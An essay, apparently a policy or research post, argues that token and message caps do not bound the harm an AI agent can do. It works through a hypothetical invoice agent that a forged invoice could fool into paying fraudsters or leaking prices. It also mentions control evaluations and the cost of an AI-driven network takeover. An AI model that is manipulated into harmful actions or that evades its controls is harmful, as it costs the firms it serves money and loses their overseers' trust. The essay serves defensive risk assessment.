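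*A Control-Theoretic Approach for Resource-Aware Consensus in Multi-Agent AI* (2026) includes a token budget in its definition of safety. It puts a group of agents in the "safe set" if their disagreement is at most a tolerance ε and their remaining token budget is at least zero. "Safe" here is a technical term for a successful end state and doesn't mean that nobody gets hurt. Ten agents that unanimously agree to pay a forged invoice, with tokens left over, would meet both conditions.

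### What laws require, and how they define serious harm

Lawmakers in several American states have chosen a weaker requirement than ControlAI's. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on requiring developers to implement and publish safety frameworks, which set out how they assess and manage serious risks. Its examples include California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's RAISE Act.

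SB 53, in force since January 2026, falls short of a bounded-operation requirement because a developer can publish a framework and follow it without showing an upper limit on what its system can do. The SEC's market access rule, with its hard limits on orders, comes closer but covers only trading.

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's advanced model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss, "arising from a single incident". The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evading control, or carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight.

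OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy for dangerous capabilities, sets a much higher threshold. The April 2025 version defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.

A cap on volume doesn't show that the harm from a single incident stays below a threshold, since the system's first act may be the harmful one. The developer would have to show how much damage one incident could do.

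A cap on the number of actions helps limit total harm once the harm from each action is also limited. If an agent can pay at most $200 at a time and make at most 100 payments a day, it would need about 137 years to steal $1 billion.

These thresholds are also far too high for most operators. A loss of $3 million could close a small firm and still fall far below California's threshold for catastrophe, so the firm has to set its own.

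### A procedure for assessing a cap

A safety case provides a useful structure for judging a cap. According to *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), it has four components: the objectives a system must meet to be safe enough, arguments that it meets them, evidence for those arguments, and the scope within which the case holds. *Safety Cases* (2024) proposes that developers specify the unacceptable outcomes early and later check whether interactions between parts of the system could cause one.

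Someone who offers a cap as proof often leaves out a step in the argument. "The agent can spend only $20 a day on computing, so it can't do serious harm" is valid only if every serious harm costs more than $20 of computing to cause. An assessor can test that step as follows:

1. List the harms the system could cause, and decide how large a loss is unacceptable.
2. Find the cheapest act that would cause each harm.
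3. Compare the cost of that act with the cap.
4. Check whether anything limits the damage one act can do.
5. Test whether the limits work.
6. State the worst case that remains.
7. Set a date for review.

### The invoice agent

A hypothetical manufacturer uses an AI agent to read incoming invoices, compare them with orders, email suppliers about discrepancies and make payments from an account that holds up to $3 million. The vendor says the agent is bounded because its running costs are capped at $20 a day and it can send at most 100 emails a day. The manufacturer can't afford to lose more than $200,000 in one incident.

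The agent normally handles 60 invoices a day. For each one it reads 20,000 tokens and writes 1,000, which costs 5 cents at the earlier prices of $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. A normal day therefore costs $3, and the cap would allow 400 invoices.

A criminal who sends a forged invoice needs the agent to process only that one. The cap would have to be below 5 cents a day to prevent this, and the agent then couldn't process genuine invoices either.

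The assessor should also look for actions that cost less than the normal task. Once the agent has been fooled, it might make another payment by reading only 2,000 tokens and writing 200, which costs 0.6 cents. The $20 budget then covers about 3,300 payments instead of 400. That would be enough to empty the account even with a limit of $2,000 per payment.

Suppose the manufacturer adds a bank-enforced payout limit of $2,000 per payment and $40,000 a day. The agent's normal payments total about $24,000 a day, and a person pays the few invoices over $2,000. This table shows what each limit does.

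| Harm | Running cost of the cheapest act | What bounds it | Worst case that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent gets stuck in a loop and runs up a bill | The whole daily budget | Running-cost cap | $20 a day |
| It sends spam from the firm's address | Under 1 cent per email | Email cap, if it counts recipients | 100 recipients a day |
| It pays one forged invoice | 5 cents | Payout limit | $2,000 |
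| It keeps paying a fraudster | 0.6 cents per further payment | Payout limit | $40,000 a day |
| It emails confidential prices to a competitor | Under 1 cent | Neither | No clear maximum |
| It tells a customer that the firm's bank details have changed | Under 1 cent | Neither | Whatever the customer pays to the wrong account |
| It accepts a long supply contract by email | Under 1 cent | Neither, because the bank doesn't see the promise | The value of the contract |
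| It fails to pay the fire insurance | Nothing | Neither | The cost of an uninsured fire |

The vendor's two caps bound only the harms in the first two rows.

The unpaid insurance premium is easy to overlook because the agent causes the harm by doing nothing. The running-cost cap can make a missed payment more likely, because an agent that uses up its budget on a busy day stops paying bills. The manufacturer could keep essential bills away from the agent, or have its accounting software alert a person when one is nearly due.

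### Testing the limits and stating the worst case

The assessor then has to test the limits, as described earlier for budgets. For the payout limit, they can try a payment of $2,001 from a test account and confirm that the bank rejects it. They should also check whether the agent can add a payee, raise its own limit, or find the login for another account.

To calculate the worst case, the assessor needs to know how long a fraud could last. Suppose a bookkeeper checks the account at 9 a.m. on weekdays and the $40,000 limit resets at midnight. A fraud that begins after Friday's check can use the allowances for Friday, Saturday, Sunday and early Monday, so the firm could lose up to $160,000, only $40,000 less than it can afford to lose. If the bank blocks the agent's payments at weekends, the maximum falls to $80,000.

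That covers only payments. The manufacturer still has no maximum for the harms the agent can do by email, so the assessor can't yet call the system bounded. The mail server could let the agent write only to suppliers' registered addresses, which would stop it from emailing competitors or customers unless they are also suppliers. The manufacturer could also show the agent only the records of the supplier whose invoice it is processing, so that it can't send one supplier's prices to another.

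The agent could still accept a contract from a supplier. The manufacturer could notify suppliers that only an order signed by a named manager is binding, but a lawyer would have to confirm that this works. Until then, the assessment should list contracts as an unbounded risk.

ControlAI's draft UK bill contains a useful model for recording all this. Before requiring developers to take precautions against certain AI capabilities, the government would have to publish an assessment that identifies the threats, explains how each precaution reduces them, and gives evidence that the precautions are adequate. It would have to review the assessment at least every six months.

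Six months is also a sensible review interval for the invoice agent, because the amount of work a fixed budget buys grows quickly. The manufacturer should review the limits sooner if it changes the model, gives the agent a new tool, or keeps more money in the account.

### What the vendor's cap deserves credit for

The vendor can fairly claim that its cap limits computing costs to $20 a day. The cap also limits how many invoices the agent can process, but that limit is more than six times the normal number, which is too high to prevent much damage.

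A cap could make it harder for an attacker to use the agent for a long attack on the manufacturer's network. But taking over AISI's practice corporate network took as few as 30 million tokens, which would cost about $6 at the average cost per token of AISI's runs. The vendor's cap would allow that much spending in one day.

A $5 cap would still cover 100 invoices but wouldn't quite pay for such an attack in one day. The attacker could resume the next day, so the lower cap would only delay the attack.

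An assessor could write that the original caps limit computing costs to $20 a day and outgoing messages to 100 a day, but do not limit losses from payments, disclosures or contracts. The vendor could put the full statement in its sales material without misleading anyone.

### Whether every conceivable act needs a limit

The vendor might object that no product could pass this assessment. Any email, including one from a human clerk, could conceivably start a chain of events that ends in disaster. If every conceivable act needed a proven maximum harm, nobody could deploy software that writes to people.

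These proposals don't set a standard strict enough for that to be a good objection. ControlAI wants a safety case about capabilities of concern, and Mateusz wants enough assurance to rule out unacceptable damage. SB 53 covers foreseeable and material risks. An assessor can similarly limit the list to foreseeable harms above a stated loss. The list would then include a forged invoice but not a payment reference that happens to trigger an unknown bug in the bank's software.

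Firms already treat employees this way. A clerk may be allowed to pay invoices up to $2,000 and need a manager's signature for larger ones. The firm can set that limit without anyone proving that the clerk could never cause a disaster by other means, such as a phone call.

The objection has more force for general-purpose products. A chatbot that answers medical questions from millions of people may give one of them an answer that kills, and its developer can't prove a maximum for the harm one answer can do. The assessor should report that the harm is unbounded, along with any evidence that it is rare. A regulator may still approve the chatbot because it rarely fails and helps far more people than it harms, but a limit of ten messages a day would not make it bounded.

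A regulator that insists on boundedness will keep some useful products off the market. Mateusz accepts this kind of loss, since Bounded AI rules out domains with large, poorly understood risks, such as automating AI safety research as a whole. starship006 would prefer simpler conditions that burden developers less, based on control evaluations, which test whether safeguards hold even if the AI tries to get around them.

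The invoice agent is much easier to assess than a medical chatbot because its job is narrow. The manufacturer can remove most of the agent's dangerous options and still get its invoices paid. If a few risks remain that nobody can quantify, such as the risk to the supply contract, a named manager can decide before the agent goes live whether to accept them.
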